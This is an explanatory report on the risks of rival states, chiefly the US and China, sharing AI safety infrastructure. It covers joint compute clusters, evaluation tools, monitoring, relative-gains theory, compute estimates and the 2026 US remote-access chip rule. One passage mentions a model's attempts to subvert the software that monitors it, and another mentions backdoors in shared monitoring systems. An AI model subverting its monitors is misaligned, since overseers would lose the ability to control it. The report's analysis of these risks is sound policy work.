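# Risks of sharing AI safety infrastructure between rival states

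## What is shared AI safety infrastructure, and what do rival states fear from it?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems reliable, under control and hard to misuse. Much of it needs equipment: large computers for experiments on large models, software for testing those models and, if governments ever sign agreements about AI, some way to check what goes on inside data centres. When several states use or run such equipment together, it becomes shared AI safety infrastructure. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, count hardware, software and organisations as infrastructure if they are outside the AI system itself and help people do safety research.

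The calls to share extend to rivals, above all the United States and China. But hardly any of this equipment is useful only for safety work. The same chips can run a safety experiment or train a model for an army, and an engineer who helps connect two national systems learns something about both. So a government considering sharing has to ask what secrets and strategic AI capability its rival would gain. Strategic AI capability means any AI ability that could shift military, intelligence or economic power between states.

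### Computing, testing and monitoring

The plainest example of shared AI safety infrastructure is an international research cluster, a large installation of AI chips that a group of states would build and pay for together. A researcher from a member state would submit a workload (a computing job, such as training, running or testing a model) and get the results back. Bucknall and colleagues think a partnership of states might need such a cluster because some safety experiments involve models so large that few academics can afford to run them. Some states have begun to provide public computing for their own researchers, as the United States does through its NAIRR pilot, but a cluster that rivals run together is still a proposal.

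Evaluation software already crosses borders. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) developed Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation developed Project Moonshot. Both are used to test AI models. Roughly, the user chooses questions or tasks, and the software sends them to a model, then records and scores the answers. In 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI models, used both in a pilot testing exercise. Bucknall and colleagues point out that neither tool was developed through international cooperation. One country wrote each tool and others ran it, which is a fairly limited form of sharing.

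Monitoring systems are the most speculative type of shared infrastructure. Several states could jointly run a body that inspects data centres. A state would declare how many AI chips a site holds and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then visit the site, or read instruments on the machines, and report whether the declaration is true. Nuclear safeguards inspections are the obvious model. States that share a research cluster could also test the technique there, by building methods for verifying computing jobs into a machine they all use.

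"Monitoring" in this literature also refers to software that watches an AI model while it works and flags or blocks dangerous behaviour. States could cooperate on testing how well this software withstands cyber-attacks or a model's attempts to subvert it. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to carry less risk than jointly testing the models themselves.

### Why a state might want to share

Clusters are expensive, so one reason to build a joint one is to split the cost, as the members of the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station did. Sharing a project does not guarantee a good outcome. For example, ITER, a fusion project that also brings rival powers together, is nine years behind schedule.

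Sharing test software also makes results comparable, which is a less obvious benefit. If a British and a Chinese laboratory test a model's ability to plan a cyber-attack with different software and scoring rules, and get different results, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the model or only about the method. With common software, each side can interpret the other's findings and build on them. This especially helps with tests in many languages, because no single country has all the linguistic and cultural knowledge they require.

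A government also has little reason to trust a safety finding from a rival's machine, but it has more reason if its own engineers helped build that machine. This matters most for monitoring, because if one side designs an inspection tool alone, the other will suspect a trick.

A leader (the state ahead, or believed to be ahead, in strategic AI capability) may even share safety technology without getting anything in return, if its own safety depends on the rival's competence. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. It helped that both governments could see the benefit of avoiding an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to show when one-way sharing can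 work. Of these conditions, simplicity carries over least well to AI clusters.

### Four risks

Ordinary safeguards for research with foreign partners focus mostly on people and institutions. Universities check collaborators against sanctions lists and ask about military links, and companies report certain investments to government screeners. Few of these checks cover how a particular technology works, and the procedures states follow when dealing directly with each other are opaque. Bucknall and colleagues try to fill that gap for AI safety by identifying four risks.

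**Advancing the global frontier.** Safety work can make AI systems more capable as a side effect. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful. Shared infrastructure raises the same worry because it can be used for many purposes. A software package that speeds up safety experiments may speed up other experiments too. The effect may be small, since developers already have plenty of infrastructure for those other experiments.

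Cooperation may give one side a **differential advantage**, improving its position relative to the other's. The laggard (the state behind in strategic AI capability) might apply the joint research results to its own programme, or benefit from the knowledge and resources it received in order to take part.

Sharing a safety tool could bring dangerous capabilities sooner or shrink the leader's advantage, and these risks can occur separately. In a toy example, the leader's best system scores 100 on an imaginary capability scale and the laggard's scores 70. If a shared tool adds 10 points to each, the gap stays at 30, but the frontier moves to 110 and any dangers of a system at that level arrive sooner. If the tool instead adds 20 points to the laggard's system and nothing to the leader's, the frontier stays at 100 but the leader's advantage shrinks from 30 points to 10.

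To tell which risk someone is worried about, one can ask whether they would still object if the state did the research alone. They might if they fear advancing the global frontier, which Bucknall and colleagues note could count against doing some projects at all, even unilaterally. A fear of differential advantage would mostly disappear, because no partner would benefit except through leaks or publication. The two fears can overlap, since a state that wants a particular gain for itself alone will also dislike an advance in the global frontier because others get it too.

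Sharing infrastructure can also **expose sensitive information**, which need not involve AI capability. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid or telephone network, researchers may need to know in detail how that network is built and where it is weak. A joint project would reveal these details to a rival. Building the infrastructure can also expose information. If the partners build on an existing national facility, its owner may have to explain how the facility works.

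**Deliberate harm.** A partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in software or hardware that both sides use. A backdoor in a monitoring system could let a state appear to comply with an agreement while breaking it. A partner could also take chips meant for safety research and use them to build something harmful. Developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws would make a backdoor easier to discover, but would not prevent the misuse of chips.

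### How the areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of possible cooperation against the four risks. Two are research on verification mechanisms (techniques for confirming a claim about an AI system or a data centre) and the writing of protocols, such as common definitions of an "AI incident". The other two are infrastructure and evaluations (the methods and content of tests).

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Gives a rival a differential advantage | Exposes sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
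|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Infrastructure rates worst, though only slightly. Protocols do well because they record what everyone already knows, and verification research does well because partners can limit it to claims they agreed on in advance. Neither is true of infrastructure. Its risk of differential advantage is rated below a plain "moderate" because the authors think shared equipment would help a rival's progress without being critical to it, and that partners would be more likely to notice such use on a shared system.

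No cell in the table is rated "high", and Bucknall and colleagues say the harder areas are still worth attempting. The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, who had no data to calculate them from and relied on argument and historical analogy, without a scoring rule or probabilities. They did not weigh the benefits of each area or claim that the four risks are a complete list. All of them work at institutions outside China. Someone in Beijing, looking at the same cluster from the side that is behind, might well worry less about differential advantage and more about what American engineers would learn.

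The categories also fit the equipment imperfectly. Evaluation software such as Inspect counts as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think that high-level frameworks of this kind probably expose nothing sensitive, so the "moderate" rating for infrastructure must come mostly from other things, such as clusters. They discuss data-centre inspectors under verification, which has milder ratings, but those ratings cover research into techniques. A permanent inspectorate with access to real sites is an organisation that supports safety work, which makes it infrastructure by their own definition. They also warn that inspectors could pick up details of installed hardware and its vulnerabilities, so the low rating for verification research does not extend to inspection.

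### What exists as of December 2026

Friendly governments test models together. In 2024, the institutes' network ran a pilot exercise, and the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The United States and China have a dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they have announced no joint testing and no joint computing or monitoring system.

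The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks then lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

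The present arrangement dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which match closely. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China's State Council uses "AI". They also differ slightly on timing, as the White House promised the next exchange by November and the State Council promised it in November.

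Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already run the trade talks, lead the dialogue. They held a first session in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, notes that the governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each would then tell the other. Even once it works, the channel will carry messages without giving either side a view into the other's machines.

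In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share their best practices for testing new models before launch, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is not yet a deal, and it covers only practices, with no mention of common software or joint tests. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, such an exchange falls somewhere between protocols and evaluations. Which it resembles more will depend on how much detail officials share, because a general testing procedure reveals little, while a technique for getting the best possible performance out of a model can help whoever learns it improve their own models.

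Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always stay under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its readout, China also promised greater cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, and Washington had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. All of these statements concern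 how each state will behave with its own systems, and none of them creates shared equipment.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters after the September summit why he would not go further: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more. His remark reflects the leading state's fear of differential advantage. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he also rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A two-country inspectorate might not count as global regulation in his sense, but it would certainly require the two countries to open up to each other.

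## When does a gain that both sides share still harm one of them?

Trump's reason for not opening up American AI to China was that America leads. That reason is puzzling if cooperation is a kind of trade, because the leader would be refusing a shared safety project even if it left both countries better off. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, international relations scholars debated why a state would refuse such a deal, though they didn't have AI in mind. They distinguish a state's absolute gain, which is what it gets from a deal, from its relative gain, which is how much more or less it gets than its partners. The same deal can bring a state an absolute gain and a relative loss.

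Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended a state's refusal of a deal that would benefit both sides. As a realist, he thought the central fact of world politics was that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. His opponents, the liberal institutionalists, accepted this but thought international institutions could still help states cooperate. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood the problem. He argued that a state with no protector depends on being strong compared with others, so it will turn down a deal, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if this means giving up large absolute gains.

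The realist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that even large gains for both sides will not lead states to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities" (quoted in Open University course material).

### How much does a gap matter?

Grieco also wrote the idea as a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces and attacks:

payoff = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

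Here k measures how much the state minds a gap in gains. Grieco thought it was above zero even between allies. Lieshout tried the formula on a state that would gain 25 while its partner gained 60, with k at 0.7. The gap is 35, so the payoff is 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, and the state accepts. But under Grieco's verbal rule, the state would refuse because its partner gains far more. Lieshout counts this as a flaw in the formula. The formula is arguably better than the verbal rule, since a government that rejected every slightly unequal deal would sign almost none.

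Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that Grieco compares the two sides' gains but leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more from it, and a state that prefers things as they are will refuse a deal even if it would gain more than its partner. So one has to measure gains against what would have happened without the deal. For example, a leader gives away at most a year's advantage by sharing test software that the laggard would have written itself within a year, but much more by sharing equipment that the laggard could never build.

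### Adding more states

Grieco's formula has only two states in it. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, asked what changes when there are more. The argument is easiest to follow with a payoff that mixes the two kinds of gain, using a weight r between 0 and 1:

payoff = (1 − r) × own gain + r × (own gain − average gain of the others)

At r = 0 the state cares only about its own gain, and at r = 1 it cares only about coming out ahead. The formula simplifies to the state's own gain minus r times the average gain of the others. (With two states it gives the same decisions as Grieco's, and a k of 1.5 corresponds to an r of 0.6.)

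Suppose state A gains 3 from a deal and state B gains 5. If A subtracts r times the other states' average gain from its own, its payoff is 3 − 5r, and it accepts only when r is below 0.6. If a state C joins and gains 3, the others' average gain falls to 4, A's payoff becomes 3 − 4r, and the limit rises to 0.75. If C instead stays outside and gains nothing, the average is 2.5 and A accepts at any r from 0 to 1, since its payoff is still 0.5 when r = 1.

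Two further cases in the table show that more states don't always help. A gains 3 in every row.

| Case | B gains | C gains | Average of the others | A accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alone | 5 | – | 5 | if r is below 0.6 |
| C joins and gains less than B | 5 | 3 | 4 | if r is below 0.75 |
| C stays outside and gains nothing | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | at any r |
| C joins and gains as much as B | 5 | 5 | 5 | if r is below 0.6 |
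| C stays outside but benefits anyway | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | if r is below about 0.55 |

An extra state helps only if it gains less than B. This is clearest when A and B both have r = 1. If they are the only two states, whatever A gains relative to B is B's loss, so no deal can please both. If there is a third state that gets nothing from the deal, A and B can both gain relative to it.

Snidal concluded that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two. He also found them less important when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Shared test software isn't much like a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains little by secretly abandoning it. A joint computing cluster is more like one if a member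 can secretly run military work on it.

But Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are much more important than the rest. That fairly describes AI, so his result is least reassuring for the rival states this report considers.

### Is the average the right measure?

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof, which he said reached the same result without those assumptions.

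A plain average makes the strong assumption that A worries equally about every other state. The United States worries more about China than about Singapore. If A puts nine-tenths of its concern on B and one-tenth on C, and C stays outside and gains nothing, A accepts only if r is below about 0.67, whereas the plain average gave no limit. If A cares only about B, the limit returns to 0.6, the same as without C.

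Outsiders who benefit for free are also a problem. A project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, claims that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods (goods that benefit everyone, including those who did not pay) when many states are involved. The claim deserves little weight by itself because it rests on the applicant's own master's dissertation, but the last row of the table shows how it could be true. If A and B pay for safety research and publish it, C gets the results for free, and A is more reluctant than if C were not there. Much AI safety research is a public good in this sense.

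Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the benefit of extra states depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. He partly disputes how to measure a relative gain, which matters when states start from different levels. If a leader at 100 and a laggard at 50 each gain 10, the difference between them is still 50, but the leader has grown by 10% and the laggard by 20%. Whether this is an even deal depends on what the capability is for. The difference might matter more if both sides are racing to a particular result, while the ratio might matter more if they are building up competing forces.

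### When can a gain become a weapon?

In these formulas, the worry about a gap is part of a state's preferences. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) instead traces the worry to the constraints states face, above all whether they can use force. A state that cares only about its own absolute gains will still fear a gap if its partner can use the extra gain to attack it later. The same gap is harmless if fighting would do too much harm for either side to consider it.

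A toy example with invented numbers shows the difference. A gains 3 and B gains 5, as before, so B ends up 2 ahead. Suppose that each unit of lead lets B seize one unit from A by force, and that a war destroys 1.5 units on each side. B attacks because it would seize 2 and lose only 1.5. A loses 3.5 in total, which is more than the 3 it gained from the deal, so it should refuse the deal even though it doesn't care about being ahead. If a war instead destroyed 3 units on each side, with the same deal and the same preferences for A, B would lose more than it seized. It therefore wouldn't attack, and A would keep its gain.

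This seems to me the most useful version of the theory for AI, because it lets a government investigate what a rival could do with a gain instead of asking how much it resents the gain. The cost of war between two nuclear powers is enormous, so most gains from a shared safety project should be tolerable. The dangerous ones would be those that lower that cost for the attacker, for instance by helping a state find the other's missile submarines or disable its command systems. In the toy example, if AI cuts the cost of war from 3 to 1.5, a lead of 2 that used to be harmless becomes a reason to attack.

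Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. In the case of AI, a state with better systems could use them to dominate markets or to bully a weaker country without using force, and a high cost of war would not prevent either.

### Small gains and decisive ones

In the toy example, B attacks only when its lead exceeds the cost of war. Suppose war costs 5 and the deal repeats every year, adding 2 to B's lead each time. After two years B leads by 4 and A is still safe. In the third year the lead reaches 6 and B attacks. Small gains can therefore add up to a large danger, but A can avoid it by leaving after the second year if it can tell how large B's lead is.

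A gain that carries a rival past the threshold in one step leaves no such time. This problem can arise even when the gain is divided evenly. If a shared tool raises a leader from 100 to 110 and a laggard from 70 to 80, the gap stays at 30, and under the weighted payoff the laggard accepts at any r below 1. But if a system at 110 could disable a rival's nuclear forces, the tool has given the leader that ability and the laggard nothing comparable. The laggard should then refuse the deal, even though it looks fair on every measure of relative gain.

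A leader can have the same fear about a laggard who is close behind. Say the leader expects to gain 3 from sharing a tool but would lose 500 if the tool took the rival past a decisive threshold. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected loss is 5 and the leader should refuse, but at 0.5% the expected loss is 2.5 and the leader should accept. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, and nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether AI has one. So two sensible officials who agree about everything else could still disagree about the deal. It helps to ask how directly the shared item contributes to capability. A form for reporting incidents is very unlikely to take anyone past a threshold, whereas a large supply of computing power might.

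### Who joins, and from how far behind?

Inviting more states into a shared system dilutes the rival's share of the gain if the newcomers gain less than the rival does. This does little for a leader concerned about one particular country. It may also make cheating harder to spot. Lieshout thinks cooperation is easier in a group small enough for members to notice when someone fails to do their part. The terms of sharing can matter more than who belongs. If B gains 5 and A gains 3, B could pay 1 unit more of the cost and A 1 unit less, so that each gains 4. In a joint cluster, the member with the most to gain would pay a larger share of the bill. Such payments can even out steady gains, but no discount would compensate a state for a rival's decisive advantage.

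Unequal starting points are harder to judge. Lieshout argues that a large difference in capabilities makes states less sensitive to gaps in gains, which seems to contradict Trump's view that a leader should keep its technology closed. Both views can hold if the risk depends on the size of the lead, since a state that is only a year or so ahead has more reason to worry about teaching a rival than one that is decades ahead.

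The history of nuclear cooperation between the United States and China is roughly consistent with this. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that when the two countries began working together after the political opening of the early 1970s, the United States led in nuclear science, power, safety and security. China had come late to all four and was eager to learn, and the Americans were eager to resume contact. The two governments still managed to open a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nuclear security organisation that helped bring experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026. China's growing strength is one possible explanation, but the two countries also fell out over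 spying, trade and Taiwan, so we cannot tell from this history how much the shrinking American lead mattered.

### What the permissive action link case supports

The leader's gift to a rival in the early 1960s, the basic design of permissive action links, makes more sense in the light of Lieshout's and Powell's arguments. These links are in essence code locks for nuclear weapons. The United States gained directly from better Soviet locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. The Soviet Union may have gained just as much or more. But a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, so Moscow could not easily turn this gain into a better attack. (A government that trusts its locks might spread its weapons more widely, so the military effect was perhaps not quite zero.)

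In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why Washington shared some nuclear safety technologies with the Soviet Union but withheld others. The complexity of the technology is an important part of the explanation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early permissive action links were simple enough to explain safely. But engineers can hardly explain a device built deep into a warhead without discussing the warhead too.

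So the case supports sharing an idea that the other side can then apply by itself. An AI equivalent might be a written procedure for deciding who can shut down a dangerous model, or a general account of how to stop thieves copying one. The case is much less informative about running equipment together. American engineers could explain a lock without operating a joint facility with Soviet engineers, and nobody could have used the explanation to run a weapons programme. A shared cluster, by contrast, needs continuing technical contact, and its chips can do military work.

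RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, but that it must avoid advancing China's AI capabilities in the process. It says the safer course may be to stay away from technical matters and work on risk management protocols or incident reporting. It also concludes from the nuclear case that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. These two pieces of advice are somewhat at odds, because experts who avoid technical subjects may never build the working relationships they would need in an emergency, when one government might suddenly want to explain a safety technique to the other.

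## How much could shared computing power add to a rival's AI capabilities?

If the United States and China built a research cluster together, China could gain strategic AI capability from it in three ways. It could run strategic work on the shared machine. It could move its existing safety work there and put the national chips this frees to another use. Or its engineers could carry skills and software home. (The United States could gain in the same ways, though the leader has less need of extra chips.)

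### Misuse, freed chips and know-how

The obvious worry is that a rival could use the shared machine for strategic work. A team could book time to study how AI models find flaws in software, which is a reasonable safety topic, and then use the results to build a tool for breaking into networks. It could also lie about what a job is for. Either way, it can't gain more computing power than its allotment, and its partners might notice.

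A shared cluster can also free a rival's own chips for other work, which is harder to object to because it breaks no rule. Suppose Chinese laboratories use 300 of their own chips for safety experiments and then get access to 500 on a shared cluster. If they move the experiments there, they can use the 300 chips at home for a military model. Monitoring the shared cluster would not reveal this, because every job on it would be safety research. Foreign aid has the same problem, since a government that receives money for schools can spend its own school budget on tanks.

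A state can free only the chips that it was already using, or would have used, for its own safety work. In this example that is 300 chips rather than 500. A state that did no safety work would free none, so this route offers most to a rival that takes safety seriously. The combined gain from misuse and freed chips can't exceed the allotment, because a shared chip can't run a military job and a relocated safety experiment at the same time.

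The gain from skills is not limited by the size of the shared cluster. Large clusters are hard to run well because chips fail, networks get congested and processors sit idle waiting for data. Engineers measure the result as utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Suppose the laggard has 10,000 chips at home running at 30% utilisation, and its engineers learn on the joint project how to reach 40%. This is equivalent to adding about 3,300 chips, far more than the 500 on the shared cluster, and the laggard keeps the gain after the project closes.

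Chinese engineers probably don't have that much left to learn from working on a shared machine. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and in 2024 published a detailed account of how it kept them busy. American engineers might learn something too. The partners could limit what anyone learns by having the host's staff run the machine while visiting researchers only submit jobs, but they would then lose the trust that comes from building the machine together.

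### Equal shares, unequal effects

An even split of shared computing power favours the state that starts with less, but only by ratio. Suppose the leader has 10 units of computing power and the laggard has 2, a ratio of 5.0. If a shared cluster adds 0.1 units to each, the totals become 10.1 and 2.1, so the ratio falls to about 4.8 while the difference stays at 8 units.

To keep the ratio at 5.0, the leader would have to take five-sixths of the machine, which the laggard would be unlikely to see as sharing. But a small machine would change the ratio only slightly if it were split equally. For equal shares to cut the ratio from 5 to 4, each side would need about 0.67 units, a third of what the laggard already has.

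This arithmetic counts the chips as new to both sides. If each state instead takes 0.1 units from its own stock and gets 0.1 back, the ratio stays the same. The laggard gains computing power only if it takes out more than it puts in, or if it gets chips it couldn't otherwise have obtained. The second condition fits China fairly well. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. China could therefore pay for half of a shared cluster in cash and get computing power that it can't legally buy elsewhere.

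### From chips to training runs

How large would a shared cluster have to be before it mattered? Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Assume 40% utilisation and 90 days without interruption, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.) The table compares clusters of several sizes with those two models. Three of the clusters are real public research machines, whose chips have about the same peak speed as an H100.

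| Cluster | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Share of GPT-4's training | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small allotment | 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 12% | 0.5% |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 84% | 3% |
| Round figure | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 154% | 6% |
| Alps, Lugano | about 10,750 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 165% | 7% |
| JUPITER, Jülich | about 24,000 | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | 370% | 15% |

Public bodies already own machines that could repeat GPT-4's training in about three months if one user had the whole machine, but no member of a shared cluster would. The JUPITER supercomputer, for example, is a joint European project. A state with a tenth of its capacity would need about 17 years to match the total computation used to train Grok 4, or more than 50 years if it had only 750 chips.

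These figures are rough. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double each chip's output, while queues, faults and other users' jobs, such as climate models, would reduce it. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are uncertain because neither developer published a total. Newer leading models have probably used more computing power than Grok 4, so a small allotment would be an even smaller fraction of what they used.

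A state can train a strong model with far less computing power than the largest training run uses. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. By that count, 750 chips could have trained it in about five months. A modest share of a joint cluster could therefore give a state a very capable model within a year, though not the world's largest.

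### What training totals leave out

A state that already has a good model may care more about running it than about training another. Models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token takes roughly two operations for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Utilisation is assumed to be only 10% this time, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. At that rate, the allotment of 750 H100s would produce about 370,000 tokens a second, enough to run some 7,400 copies at once if each writes 50 tokens a second.

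Several thousand copies of an AI model could search software for weaknesses or sort intercepted messages day and night. An allotment of computing power that is tiny compared with what Grok 4's training used could therefore do the work of quite a large staff, though its value would depend on how good the state's model is.

Chips are also valuable for experiments. Developers test ideas on small models before training a large one, and the published compute total for the final model usually excludes these tests. The 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 750 chips is enough for 230 experiments of 10²² FLOP each. If one leads to a better training method, the state can use that method on every chip it owns. Experiments are also the use that most resembles honest safety research.

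Adapting an existing model takes even less computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so further training of the same 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of specialist material would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would finish in a little over half an hour. The danger of a shared cluster therefore depends on what models its members could bring to it, as well as how many chips it has.

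### The American limit on rented computing

In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released an interim final rule limiting how much computing power from advanced chips Chinese companies may use remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026). BIS could still change the rule after that.

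Before the rule, Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that demand for the chips rose in neighbouring countries as it fell in China. BIS had advised that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and calls the new rule a significant exception to it. Cloud companies had worked on the old understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

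The new rule still regulates shipments of hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832 (989.5 × 16), so 758 H100s exceed the limit. According to the National Law Review, only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are needed to exceed it.

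The limit is therefore almost equal to the small allotment in the table above. But TPP measures speed, and lawyers summarising the rule mention no minimum period of use. A data centre would apparently exceed the limit by giving a Chinese company 800 H100s for one day, but not by giving it 700 for a year, which is about 320 times as much computing.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of more than twenty countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access for a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

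BIS counts the combined computing power of "linked data centres" towards the limit, so dividing the chips among several buildings doesn't avoid it. Linked data centres are separate sites that share resources and work as one system, even if only a digital network connects them.

The supplier must also check its customer's customers. It must obtain the data centre's own screening records, which have to cover both direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

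Chips already installed in a data centre can also need a licence. Another summary in the National Law Review (2026) points out that if the operator later starts giving restricted companies more computing power than the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the 12,000,000 TPP limit to apply here too.

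### Would the rule cover a joint research cluster?

That would depend first on where the partners put it.

| Location of the cluster | What US export rules require |
|---|---|
| United States | The new limit on remote access does not apply |
| Most of Europe | A licence if restricted companies get more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | A licence for the chips whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
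| China | A licence under older controls, which BIS will normally refuse for the most advanced chips |

The American row looks odd because the rule controls exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A cluster in Singapore, which might seem a natural neutral host, would face more American paperwork than one in Switzerland.

In Europe, the next issue would be who uses the machine. The rule's main control covers "companies", which may not include a Chinese university or state laboratory. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, describes the restricted users more broadly as "entities", including those that people or organisations in the listed countries own or control. That would include most Chinese public institutions. An older control on chip exports also uses the word "entity",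 and BIS now interprets it as applying when a Chinese entity is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing. A Chinese partner with exactly half of a cluster would not meet that threshold.

An international organisation headquartered in Geneva would not be a restricted company. But if a Chinese company ran jobs on the organisation's cluster, or received models trained there, the access could still count as "for" that company. Joint safety research that produced a published report would seem to carry less legal risk than research that produced a model for all the partners to use.

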